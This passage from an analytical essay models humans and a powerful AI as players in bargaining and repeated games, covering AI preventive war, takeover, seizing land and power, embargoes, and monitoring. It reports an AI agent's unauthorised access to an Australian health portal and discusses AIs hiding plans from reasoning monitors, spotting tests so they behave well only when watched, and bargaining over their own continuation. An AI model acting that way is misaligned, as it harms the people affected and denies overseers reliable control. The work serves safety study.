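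An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. If the AI would win 70 per cent of the wars it started and 40 per cent of those humans started, it would need 56 a year to keep the peace and humans would need 48, a total of 104 when there is only 100 to share. Powell argues that a side that keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike first, which shifts power just as the AI's growth does. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. Europe's leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

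Slower growth makes peace easier. If the AI's chance of winning rose by 5 points a year for ten years, and it left humans all 100 in each of those years, waiting would be worth up to 61.7 a year to them at δ = 0.95, more than the 56 from war. But the AI might start leaving them less, because their threat to attack would weaken every year. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities for this reason. He expects AI to gain power in sudden jumps, because new abilities can appear abruptly as systems grow and because AIs may learn to improve themselves.

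Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and a war followed. Data centres and power stations conceded to an AI might likewise help it press for more. Powell also recounts Fearon's later result that if each concession shifts the balance only slightly, the two sides never fight, because one side always demands just enough to leave the other indifferent between giving in and going to war. Humans could hand over control of an economy in this way without refusing ever looking better.

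These models also imply that the rising side will keep the peace while it grows, because it will be stronger later. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were weak but rising states when they went to war in the Second World War, so a rising AI might not wait either.

### A dead hand

Fearon notes that preventive war would be unnecessary if the declining side could commit to fighting later instead of accepting worse terms. A dead hand makes this commitment by retaliating automatically. The Soviet Union built one, called Perimeter, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites it as a credible commitment that is almost impossible to call off. Goldstein and Salib, writing about rival states, think more nuclear states might build such systems if AGI threatened their arsenals.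 The device might launch unless someone regularly cancelled the launch. A weaker state could even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile in a remote place, because enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous.

Against an AI, a dead hand would have to destroy something the AI wanted. A nuclear winter would ruin harvests, which an AI doesn't need, so chip factories and power stations would be better targets. In the example with 100 to divide, suppose a dead hand raised the destruction from 20 to 50 per cent whenever the AI attacked. The AI's payoff from a war next year would fall from 64 to 0.8 × 50 = 40. It would then gain nothing by abandoning the 60–40 split, and humans would have no reason to attack this year, since they would get 60 from the split and 56 from attacking.

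*Strategies to Prevent AI Annihilation*, a post on the LessWrong forum, proposes telling a superintelligence about a "stochastic dead man's switch". It assumes that keeping everyone alive would take very few resources compared with a fleet of spacecraft. If it took a millionth of the AI's resources, a one-in-500,000 chance of losing half of them would be an equal expected loss. The threat could still fail, because a superintelligence might be more than 99.9998 per cent sure that it could disable the switch or that the humans were bluffing.

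A dead hand might also go off by mistake. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board, although its operators had a minute to override it. If a dead hand had a 1 per cent chance of triggering by accident each year, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of doing so within fifty years.

Even a reliable device would deter only the largest breaches. As Goldstein and Salib note, America's nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans would not risk a nuclear war over it. Likewise, if an AI took control in small steps, humans might never find any single step worth destroying half the world's resources to prevent. And if the AI attacked anyway, the device would reduce what the AI gained but not what humans lost.

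*Lessons from the Cold War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a deterrent that needs no device. If people vanished today, AI systems would eventually stop working, because people keep the data centres and power grids running. The deterrent can't be triggered by accident, and nobody has to decide to carry it out. It would disappear once AIs could run the infrastructure themselves, so the post suggests delaying handing it over to them.

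## What the weaker side can withhold

People can lower an AI's payoff by damaging something it has or by withholding something it wants, such as the upkeep of its data centres. Withholding works as long as people can stop supplying the AI and it has no good substitute. It doesn't require weapons or a way to reach the AI.

A trigger strategy deters a breach by lowering the offender's later payoff, whatever causes the drop. In the unequal game between humans and an AI, seizing cuts the AI's later income from 6 a round to 3 only because humans stop producing. The 3 is its outside option, meaning what a player gets without the other side's cooperation. The AI's dependence on humans can therefore substitute for parity, but only while its outside option is poor. If the AI could earn as much without people as from trade, no discount factor δ would be high enough to deter it from seizing, and the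 same is true when a takeover is profitable.

A threat to withhold is also more credible than many threats of punishment. Once the AI seizes everything, humans gain nothing by producing, so they would stop out of self-interest.

### Leaving for a rival AI

In Thompson's first model, humans decided whether to punish an AI that stole their zinc. He then considers three cases in which the AI is too strong to punish. In the first, several equally strong AIs each control an area, and people can move part of their zinc production between areas. The local AI can steal all the zinc or skim, taking less so that people stay. If it steals, people leave for good, and it earns less from what remains.

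With invented numbers, stealing brings the AI 10 once and 2 a round after that, and skimming brings 6 a round. It prefers to skim if

6 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ / (1 − δ)

and so if δ is at least 0.5. The threat to leave is credible as long as the rival would take less than everything. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent.

How much people keep depends on what they would have if they left. If a rival AI would take 70 per cent of what they produce, and they would lose the equivalent of another 10 per cent by moving, the local AI can take almost 80 per cent before they do better by leaving. If the AIs all agree to take 95 per cent, which Thompson accepts might happen, people gain nothing by moving. The threat to leave is weakest for people who live off things they can't take with them, such as farmland or a river.

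Competition reduces theft in this model but never ends it. Thompson assumes that the AI would earn less by paying for zinc than it would from what is left after people flee, so it never trades.

The freedom to leave can also help a cheat. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study players who meet in pairs, can leave at any time, and know nothing about a new partner's past. In their main example, full cooperation gives each player 8 a round, while cheating a cooperating partner gives 17. If everyone cooperated fully from the first meeting, a cheat could leave after each round and get 17 from a new partner every time.

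Fleischmann and colleagues discourage players from cheating one partner and moving on to another by making the start of every relationship unrewarding, which they call "hazing". Partners earn 1 each in the first round, 2 each in the second and 8 each from then on, and anyone who cheats has to start again with someone new. A player who cheats in every second round averages 6, and one who cheats in every third round averages about 6.7. An honest and very patient player also goes through the hazing but averages close to 8. The threat to leave therefore restrains an AI that has to stay where its suppliers are. It does much less to restrain one that can keep finding new people who don't recognise it, unless those people insist on small deals first.

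### A monopolist that taxes

In Thompson's next case people have nowhere else to go, because there is one dominant AI or because its rivals have joined it. He borrows an argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a ruler with a lasting hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in the country's output. If the AI takes everything this year, people have little reason to produce zinc next year. So it may prefer to tax them, giving nothing in return but leaving them enough to make work worthwhile.

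The AI taxes rather than steals if

δ ≥ (steal − tax) / (steal − later takings)

If the AI gets 10 from stealing, or 6 a round from taxing, and can take only 2 a round after a theft, the threshold is 4/8 = 0.5. This is the same as when people could flee, because the AI loses the same amount whether the zinc goes to a rival or nobody produces it. If plunder did less lasting harm and the AI could take 5 a round afterwards, the threshold would be 0.8. If later takings stayed at 2 but the AI could raise at most 3 a round in tax, it would be 0.875.

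Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But δ also depends on whether the AI expects to be in control next year. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance each year that a rival or its developers will remove it, its δ is at most 0.4 and it will steal, however long it could otherwise live.

A patient AI might limit its own power, as rulers have sometimes done to encourage investment. Suppose people would produce 100 if they kept everything, and 1 less for every percentage point of tax they expected to pay. The AI does best with a tax of 50 per cent, when people produce 50 and it gets 25. At 80 per cent they produce 20 and it gets 16. If the AI announces 50 per cent but people expect it to take 80, they still produce only 20, and a 50 per cent tax brings in 10. The AI therefore gains 15 a round from being believed, so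 it has reason to set up a fixed tax schedule or a hard cap on its share that people can trust.

Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised the value of the work, and would avoid cruelty that reduced it. These incentives protect people only as far as their output depends on their wellbeing. The AI would have no reason to feed people who were too old or ill to work, unless neglecting them made the others work less. It would also have a reason to use terror if terror produced more zinc than good treatment.

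### Paying for goods that don't exist yet

The last case is an AI that has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no later income to protect, so it takes any stock of zinc that people have. People foresee this and produce only what they need to live on.

The AI can then steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay now for zinc that they will produce later. Say that these options are worth 1, 3 and 6 to it, and that it values a delivery in the next period at β times its value today. It pays in advance if

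6β ≥ 3, that is, β ≥ 0.5

In general, β must be at least the payoff from ignoring people divided by the payoff from trade. Thompson takes the idea from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa, in which producers dealt with bandits on credit.

The AI has to pay first, because its strength makes its promises worthless. People can then be relied on to keep their side of the bargain, because the AI would take what they had if they didn't. They also don't need to organise to hold back their output, since anyone who built up a stock would only lose it to the AI.

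Some goods would protect people better than others if the AI handed them over in advance. It could take back machines or computers, but not food that people had already eaten or a cure they had learned to make. The argument also assumes that the AI can't stay. If it could guard people while they worked, it could force them to produce the zinc without giving them anything in return.

Thompson describes people's position as worse in each successive case, but his payoffs don't support this when the AI is patient. People then receive the full gains from trade in the last case, whereas under the monopolist they pay tax and get nothing in return.

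### Whether plunder lowers later income

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can't impose credible sanctions, humans have no way to leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He therefore thinks standard accounts are incomplete, since they treat power and misaligned goals as enough for doom.

They are incomplete only if the AI wants what people produce. Thompson gives two reasons why plunder would reduce its later income: people with nothing to gain stop working, and plunder may destroy workers and equipment. Neither reason matters if the AI can put its own machines on the land it has seized. Then its later takings are whatever the machines earn. In the example where stealing brings 10 and taxing 6:

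| AI's income per round after plunder | δ needed for it to tax instead |
|---|---|
| 2 (a demoralised population) | 0.5 |
| 4 (poor machines) | 0.67 |
| 5.5 (machines nearly as good as taxed people) | 0.89 |
| 6 or more | Not possible |

Once machines are better than people, a more patient AI has more reason to replace people, just as it had more reason to go to war. If the machines would earn 7 a round but cost 20 to build, the AI does better by replacing people than by taxing them forever when δ is above about 0.94.

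Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them in passing, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But this works only if they have something the AI wants, so it depends on whether human work would still be worth something to an AI that could do all of it better. Thompson thinks it would, because the AI might do better to focus on designing nanomachines than on making zinc.

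### The lawyer and the accountant

The argument that human work would keep its value rests on comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein explain it with Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant who would prepare Alice's tax return in an hour for $300. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she is $200 better off hiring Betty. Betty gets the work even though she is worse at both jobs, because Alice can earn more in that half-hour than Betty charges.

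In their AI version, an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers is better than people at every task involved, including looking after its own computers. Maintenance would still take effort away from finding primes, so the AI might hire people to maintain the server racks and give them in return something it can provide with little effort, such as a vaccine formula. Salib and Goldstein credit the economist Noah Smith with a similar argument that human labour would stay valuable in a world of superhuman AIs.

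Alice hires Betty because her own time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to be short of time. Salib and Goldstein think it would more probably be short of computer chips or energy, and the result depends on which of the two is scarce.

If chips are scarce, an AI can still gain from trading with people. Suppose a repair would use one hour of chip time, which is worth 50 to the AI when spent on finding primes. A person could do the repair in exchange for food and medicine that cost the AI 5 to provide. People don't need specialised chips to live, so hiring them frees up chips. Making the AI more intelligent doesn't remove this advantage, because there are always more primes to find.

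Trade fails if energy is scarce. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, and growing its food takes much more energy than that. If a robot could do a day's repairs with one kilowatt-hour, a person paid only in food would still use more energy for the same work. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI in this situation would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

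They conclude that trade based on comparative advantage could last a very long time, as long as the AI stays short of something human workers hardly use and always has a valuable use for more of it. The first condition may be hard to maintain. An AI that lacked chips would have good reason to build chip factories, and each new chip would need power. Human work is useful to the AI while chips are scarce, but if power became the scarce resource instead, the AI could end up competing with people for it.

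Trade could also rest on things other than comparative advantage. People might stay better than AIs at a few tasks, perhaps because the training data for those tasks are hard to get. AIs trained on human writing might prefer to have people do certain things, though Salib and Goldstein call this speculative. Spending can also shift towards whatever remains slow to produce. Farming and manufacturing became much more efficient in the twentieth century, and their share of the economy fell as their products got cheaper. If AI made most goods cheap, the work that only people did might likewise take a growing share. Humans could also sell land and minerals, but this trade would end once they had sold them all. Salib and Goldstein accept that private rights for AIs would then no longer keep humans safe unless human labour was still valuable.

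### Wages that people can live on

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage, even where it holds. Yudkowsky (2024) makes this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either quantity. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 extra buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both work less even though Freedonia makes both foods faster.

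The calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. Yudkowsky points out that horses could end up in glue factories after cars arrived, because a horse's work wasn't always worth the hay needed to keep it alive. Europeans also didn't always gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, since people's labour may be worth less than the land they live on.

Suppose a person's work is worth 3 a day to an AI, and the person lives off a garden whose land and sunlight the AI could use to produce 5 a day. Any wage below 3 that the person would accept makes both better off than no trade, as the theorem implies. But if the AI takes the garden, it loses the work worth 3 and gains 5. The AI therefore does better by trading than by leaving the person alone, and better still by taking the garden.

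Yudkowsky argues mainly against the claim that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If an AI used all of the Sun's output, leaving that much for people would take the same share of its income as $77 is of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault doesn't send strangers $77 just because he can afford it. He also wouldn't pay $77 for a cookie that was worth that much to him if he could buy one for less elsewhere. To buy their sunlight, people would have to use it to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce with it.

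*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a LessWrong post that responds to Yudkowsky, likewise explains why the theorem of comparative advantage doesn't save horses from slaughter. Unlike horses, people can own property. Someone who owns land can live on rent even if their work is worth less than their food, so people could do well in an economy of AIs that paid them little for labour, provided that the AIs respected property. Salib and Goldstein want courts to enforce property rights, but a court can protect people's property only while the AIs gain more from keeping the peace than from overthrowing the court.

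Keeping people alive would take little energy, but this gives an AI less reason to do it than it may seem. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would be enough to run every living human body. An AI that cared even slightly about people could supply that. An AI that wanted only trade would compare what people produced with what else it could do with the same 800 gigawatts, and having plenty of energy would not change the answer. The case against supporting people is also strongest early on, when an AI has only the Earth to draw on and the land and power that people use are a large share of what it can reach.

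Yudkowsky's objection shows that people can't infer their safety from the theorem. They would need to know how much their work was worth to an AI compared with the resources they used. While the AI still lacked good robots, their work might be worth far more than their upkeep, so the objection doesn't show that it would find them unprofitable.

### The merchant guild

So far we have treated the people who withhold as one player. In practice, a single person who refused to work for an AI would hardly affect it. Medieval merchants had the same problem with the rulers of the cities where they traded. A ruler strong enough to protect foreign merchants was also strong enough to rob them. In 1283 Edward I complained that merchants were staying away from England because their property wasn't safe there. Merchants could rarely attack a city, because it was far away and fortifications were then better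 than the weapons used against them. But they could stop coming, and the ruler would lose their taxes.

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, used a repeated game to argue that merchant guilds arose because a boycott by one merchant was too weak a threat to a ruler. When trade reaches its most valuable level, one more merchant adds almost nothing to its total value, so a ruler loses almost nothing by driving one away. Greif sets out the full model in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a chapter in his later book.

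In an example with invented numbers, x merchants visit a city and the value of trade is 200x − x², which peaks at 10,000 when there are 100 merchants. The ruler takes 10 per cent in tax and spends 5 per cent on protecting merchants, which leaves 500 a round. By neglecting to protect one merchant, the ruler saves 5. If the victim never returns, trade falls only to 9,999, and the ruler's income falls by 0.05 a round. At δ = 0.9, these future losses add up to 0.45. If two friends leave with the victim, the losses add up to 4.05, still less than the 5 saved. In the chapter's model, which has a very large number of small merchants, a boycott by only the victims and their associates cannot protect trade at its most valuable level.

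If all 100 merchants stay away after any breach, the ruler loses 500 a round, or 4,500 in total. Even neglecting every merchant at once would save only 500, so the ruler protects them all. The ruler now weighs the gain from cheating one merchant against the loss of everyone's taxes, although no merchant has become any stronger.

### Why embargoes leak

A joint embargo gives each merchant a reason to break it, because those who keep trading face less competition and the ruler has more reason to treat them well. If only ten kept coming, trade would be worth 190 to each, compared with 100 at full volume, and the ruler would lose far more by driving one away. By the chapter's formula, the ruler could credibly protect as many as 94 of the 100 merchants during an embargo. The ruler could therefore save 30 by cheating six merchants, and would lose only 16.2 in total if the other 94 ignored the embargo.

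A guild had to control its own members for an embargo to work. In 1284, after Norwegians had pillaged a German ship, German towns banned exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. Famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. When Bremen refused to join the embargo, the other towns shut its merchants out of all the German trading offices abroad. Guilds often held valuable privileges in their home towns too, and a member who broke an embargo could lose access to them.

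In Bruges, embargoes protected German merchants better once their home towns could enforce them. In 1280, after repeated abuses, the German merchants there moved their trade to another town, along with most of the other foreigners. Bruges negotiated, and they came back two years later. It then respected the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans, whose local office had no power over merchants in their home towns. By 1307 the German towns could enforce an embargo on their own merchants, and one lasting until 1309 forced Bruges to keep its agreements. During another embargo in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to abandon it. Cologne refused, and in 1360 Bruges came to terms with the Hansa, the league of German trading towns.

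Embargoes didn't always work. In 1340 Genoa declared one against Tabriz, in Persia, whose ruler had confiscated Genoese goods. The ruler promised compensation and better treatment, the merchants returned, and many were robbed and killed. When a later ruler invited them back, they stayed away because he couldn't give them the guarantees they wanted.

Economists also disagree about how much the guild's discipline mattered. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) show in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that whether a single merchant's boycott fails depends on how the model counts the cost of protection. In the example, the ruler saves the average cost of protection, 5, by neglecting one merchant. If the ruler saved only the extra cost that this merchant caused, 5 per cent of the 1 that the merchant added to trade, he would save 0.05 and lose 0.45, so one merchant's boycott would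 be enough to deter the neglect. They also argue that guilds could make embargoes self-enforcing by demanding compensation for the victims before trade resumed, as they often did. A guild would then have to limit its membership but wouldn't need to punish members who broke ranks. They mention a rival account by Dessi and Ogilvie, in which guilds and rulers colluded to restrict trade at everyone else's expense.

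The history still suggests how people might restrain an AI that is stronger than any one of them. If an AI depended on the work of billions of people, each of them would be in the position of the hundredth merchant, so it could mistreat a few million without losing much. A joint refusal would have to include most of them. The AI could offer medicines to any country that abandoned the refusal, as Bruges offered privileges to Cologne. No organisation today has the power over governments that the Hansa had over its towns.

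A powerful AI might even want people to organise. Medieval rulers often granted foreign merchants the right to hold assemblies and elect their own officials, and Greif's chapter explains this by the rulers' need to make their promises credible. Merchants were willing to bring more goods when they could punish a ruler for breaking a promise. An AI that wanted people to invest in producing zinc could likewise gain by letting them form a body able to stop the supply.

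The merchants in the model are interchangeable. If a few firms supplied something the AI couldn't get elsewhere, losing even one of them might hurt it, and a small group could enforce an embargo much more easily than all of humanity could. But the AI would also have the most reason to learn to make those goods itself.

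## What each side can see of the other

Before the merchants could boycott a city, they had to learn that its ruler had cheated someone. Players using trigger strategies likewise have to learn that a partner has defected. The calculation that gave δ ≥ 0.35 for the prisoner's dilemma assumed that they learn this as soon as the round ends. Real players may learn much later or never, and sometimes they suspect a partner who has done nothing wrong.

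### Perfect, public and private monitoring

Under perfect monitoring, every player sees exactly what the others did in each round. Under imperfect monitoring, players see only noisy or partial signs of those actions. Economists call imperfect monitoring public if everyone sees the same signs and private if each player sees different ones.

Suppose two villages share a lake, agree to limit their catch, and both follow grim trigger. If an official survey of the fish is published each year, the monitoring is public. After a bad survey, each village expects the other to start overfishing, so it overfishes too, which makes the threat credible. Without a survey, each village sees only its own catch. If one has a poor year, it believes the other kept the agreement, so bad luck is the most likely explanation. The other village doesn't know about the poor catch and still means to cooperate. Overfishing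 would bring a brief gain and start a feud, so a patient village ignores the poor catch. But if both villages ignore poor catches, neither has a reason to keep to the limit.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) mentions several ways around this problem, such as letting the players communicate or having them review each other's conduct over long periods. In *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, Hörner and Olszewski (2006) prove that a version of the folk theorem still holds when signals are private but almost public, so that each player can be fairly sure what the others saw.

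### When a bad sign may be innocent

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could police itself when demand is uncertain. Its members agree to limit output to keep the price high, but each could profit by secretly producing more. They all see the market price, but they cannot tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. So they agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then resume the cartel.

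In equilibrium no firm cheats. Each firm can work out what the others will find most profitable, so when the price falls, they all know that weak demand caused it. They start a price war anyway, because if they let low prices pass, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. Once the war has started, no firm gains by stopping alone, because competing is the best reply to rivals who compete.

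Punishment can be expensive even when nobody has cheated. In an example from Green and Porter, firms see prices once a week, and each week there is a 2.5 per cent chance that weak demand sets off a ten-week price war. A war starts about once a year, so the firms spend a fifth of their time punishing one another. These figures are close to Porter's own estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

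Milder punishment can reduce the loss from false alarms. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0, suppose both players hear an alarm half the time when one of them defects and 10 per cent of the time when neither does. At δ = 0.8, punishing for ever after an alarm deters defection, but honest players average only 26.3 a round. Punishing for three rounds also deters it and raises the average to 27.9, but two rounds would be too few. No rule can give them the full 30, because alarms must sometimes lead to punishment to deter defection, and some alarms are false.

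Humans who used such a rule on an AI would sometimes have to stop trading with a system they believed was innocent. If they forgave it whenever the evidence looked weak, an AI that could predict this would have reason to cheat in ways that left only weak evidence.

### Telling suspects apart

The firms in Green and Porter's cartel can't tell from a low price who caused it. Even if they suspected one member, they couldn't punish it without hurting the rest, because they can choose only how much to produce.

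In 1994 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for repeated games with noisy public signals. Its main requirement, called pairwise identifiability, is that the signals let players distinguish statistically between one player's deviations and another's. If this holds, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs. Capitaine and colleagues point out that the proof shows suitable strategies exist but doesn't construct them.

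Suppose two AI systems, A and B, run a city's power grid, and neglect by either makes a blackout more likely. If humans see only whether there was a blackout, they can't use it to shift rewards from one system to the other. Giving some of A's work to B after each blackout, for example, would give B a reason to cause them. Humans would have to cut both systems' rewards, as in the cartel, so a careful system would lose rewards when the other was careless.

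Now suppose that neglect by A tends to overheat transformers, while neglect by B tends to cause switching faults. Neither fault proves neglect, since both also happen by chance. But humans can move work from A to B after a transformer overheats, and from B to A after a switching fault. Each system then tends to lose work by its own neglect, and the other gains that work, so false alarms no longer waste anything. This might be difficult if A and B are copies of the same AI, because their neglect could leave the same signs.

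### The price of poor detection

In the running prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a player who defects is caught with probability q. (The partner can't tell from its own payoff, perhaps because payoffs arrive late or mixed with other income.) Defecting still gains 7 now, but the later losses, worth 13δ / (1 − δ) in total, follow only if the partner finds out. Cooperation is worth keeping up if

7 ≤ q × 13δ / (1 − δ), that is, q ≥ 7(1 − δ) / (13δ)

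When detection is certain (q = 1), this condition becomes δ ≥ 0.35. The same condition applies to a player who plans to defect in every round until caught, because that player faces the same choice each time.

| Discount factor (δ) | Lowest chance of detection that sustains cooperation (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 |

A patient player needs very little watching, as long as the gain from a breach is small. At δ = 0.8, deterring a breach that gained 26 instead of 7 would require a detection rate q of one half, and no detection rate could deter one that gained more than 52. False alarms also raise the required detection rate. If the players punish forever after any alarm and a breach gains 7, each percentage point of false alarms adds about one and a half points to q, so false alarms in 10 per cent of rounds raise the minimum from 0.13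 to 0.29.

Capitaine and colleagues study cheating that takes time to detect. Players agree to choose their moves at random with set probabilities, but each sees only the moves the others make, so a single odd move doesn't prove cheating. The players keep testing whether the record of moves fits the agreement, and they switch permanently to punishment once the evidence of cheating is strong enough. The longer the tests take to detect cheating, the more patient the players must be for the agreement to hold.

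The same thing happens in the running prisoner's dilemma. If a breach comes to light only after τ rounds, a defector gets 37 in each of those rounds and 17 afterwards, and the condition becomes

δ^τ ≥ 0.35

If cheating goes undetected for τ = 10 rounds, δ must be at least 0.90 to sustain cooperation, and at τ = 100 it must be at least 0.99. Slow detection therefore makes future punishment a weaker deterrent. A player with a δ of 0.9 who can cheat for ten rounds has no more reason to cooperate than a player with a δ of 0.35 whose partner notices at once.

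A more cautious test produces fewer false accusations but usually takes longer to detect cheating. Capitaine and colleagues' condition also allows for false accusations, so the 0.35 in the formula rises to 0.425 if the chance of ever wrongly starting the punishment is 5 per cent. They offer two kinds of test. One keeps the risk of false punishment low however long the game lasts, but deters only cheats who stick to a fixed pattern. The other examines the record in batches and deters any pattern of cheating, but doesn't limit the risk of false punishment over the whole game.

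Deterrence depends on how detection times vary, as well as on the average delay. At δ = 0.8, a q of 0.135 is just enough to sustain cooperation, and it takes 7.4 rounds on average to catch a player who cheats every time. If every breach were detected after exactly seven rounds, cooperation would collapse, because a loss seven rounds away is discounted to 0.8⁷, or 0.21, of its value. Players give earlier losses more weight, so a chance of being caught immediately deters them more than certain detection after a similar average delay. Surprise audits should therefore deter an AI better than scheduled reviews with the same average delay.

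Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that no strategies can sustain cooperation if the detectability of deviations is very small compared with the players' impatience, 1 − δ. They measure detectability by how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player's move produces a signal that is sometimes wrong. If the signals are right 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.99, their bound allows mutual cooperation in up to about 98 per cent of rounds, with later rounds counting for less. If the signals are right only 51 per cent of the time, δ has to be about 0.9999 for the bound to allow that much cooperation.

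The limit holds even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and advises the players what to do, so better information sharing can't remove it. More frequent dealings don't necessarily help either. An AI that deals with people a thousand times a day instead of once has a per-round δ much closer to 1, but if each dealing leaves a thousandth as much evidence, humans are no better placed to deter it.

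### What people can see of an AI

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents presented to parliament, the access took place on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and staff there first saw the message the next day, 84 days after the access.

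Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister complained of OpenAI's delay and that an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend, and that it had found no evidence that patient records had been accessed.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent was weighing a bargain with Australia, so the case is evidence about detection, not about whether AIs keep agreements. It also doesn't show how many similar breaches remain undetected. It does show that the injured side may depend on the AI's developer to learn what happened. A developer may have reasons to say little or to wait, and each day of delay makes punishment a weaker deterrent.

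The effect of an 84-day delay depends on how much the AI values future payoffs. If a round is a day, the condition δ^τ ≥ 0.35 requires a daily δ of about 0.988. An AI with that δ would give payoffs a year away only about 1 per cent of the weight of today's, so the delay wouldn't stop humans from deterring an AI with long-term goals. It would stop them from deterring an agent that cared only about a task it would finish within the hour.

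Developers can often see more than an outside government can. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a plan to cheat may appear there before any harm is done. This reasoning is a useful signal, but the AI produces it, and it may leave out things that influenced the decision. Punishing the AI for what its reasoning reveals could also make the reasoning less useful. Suppose that reading a model's reasoning exposes 40 per cent of its breaches, and that training the model not to write suspicious things cuts this to 10 per cent without changing what it does. At δ = 0.8, the detection rate would fall from well above the threshold of 0.13 to below it, while the written record would look better.

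Humans can also stage temptations, by putting an AI in an invented situation where it seems able to cheat unobserved. Suppose that a share f of rounds are tests of this kind, that cheating in a test gains nothing and always leads to punishment, and that humans never catch cheating anywhere else. At δ = 0.8, punishment costs the AI 52 in total, so cheating doesn't pay if

7(1 − f) ≤ 52f

and so if f is at least 0.12. Testing in about one round in eight would make up for seeing nothing in the others. This works only if the AI can't tell the tests from real life. If it can, it will behave well in the tests, and humans will wrongly conclude that they can trust it.

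### What an AI can see of people

An AI usually knows only what people show it about its situation. It may have no memory of earlier conversations and no way to look outside the current one. If a developer promises to keep a model running in return for honest work and then deletes it, the model will probably never find out.

The detection formula applies to humans too. If an AI has no chance of catching a human breach, humans gain by defecting in the running prisoner's dilemma, and an AI that foresees this defects as well. So humans can't secure cooperation just by watching the AI more closely. In the unequal game, humans gain nothing by withholding from an AI that trades, so it has no need to watch them. Real dealings probably lie between the two. If humans want to retrain or replace an AI that has kept its side of a bargain, as Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do, it matters a great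 deal that the AI can't see whether humans keep theirs.

Invented situations make this worse. Suppose humans ask an AI to give up something worth 5 now, such as a chance to copy itself, for a later reward worth 20. If the AI thinks four in five such offers are tests with no real reward, the offer is worth only 4 to it, and it refuses. The reward would have to be worth more than 25 for the AI to accept. Realistic tests help humans deter cheating, but they can also make human promises nearly worthless to the AI.

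Humans could avoid some of this by inventing temptations but never promises. The AI would still need a way to recognise a real promise. A developer could publish a cryptographic key so widely that models would learn it from public text, then sign each real promise with the matching secret key. An AI able to check the signature would know that no outsider had forged the promise. But the developer also controls the model's training data and the tools it would use for checking, so the developer could still deceive it. Even a genuine signature doesn't guarantee that the developer will keep the promise.

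Giving the AI the extra computing time in advance solves that last problem, because the AI no longer needs to trust anyone to provide it. But the AI could then break its side of the bargain, so humans would want to provide the time in small instalments. Humans could also place the reward with an independent organisation, though the AI would need some way to confirm that the organisation existed.

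Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a related method called disarmament, in which players take turns permanently giving up some of their options. Each has to be able to confirm that the other has taken a step before taking the next, and the steps have to be arranged so that nobody gains by stopping halfway, which isn't always possible. They think the method may suit AI, because programmers can add lines of code that rule out certain strategies. Humans would find it harder to give up options permanently in a way that an AI could confirm, since a company can reverse a policy and a parliament can repeal a law.

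### Programs that read each other

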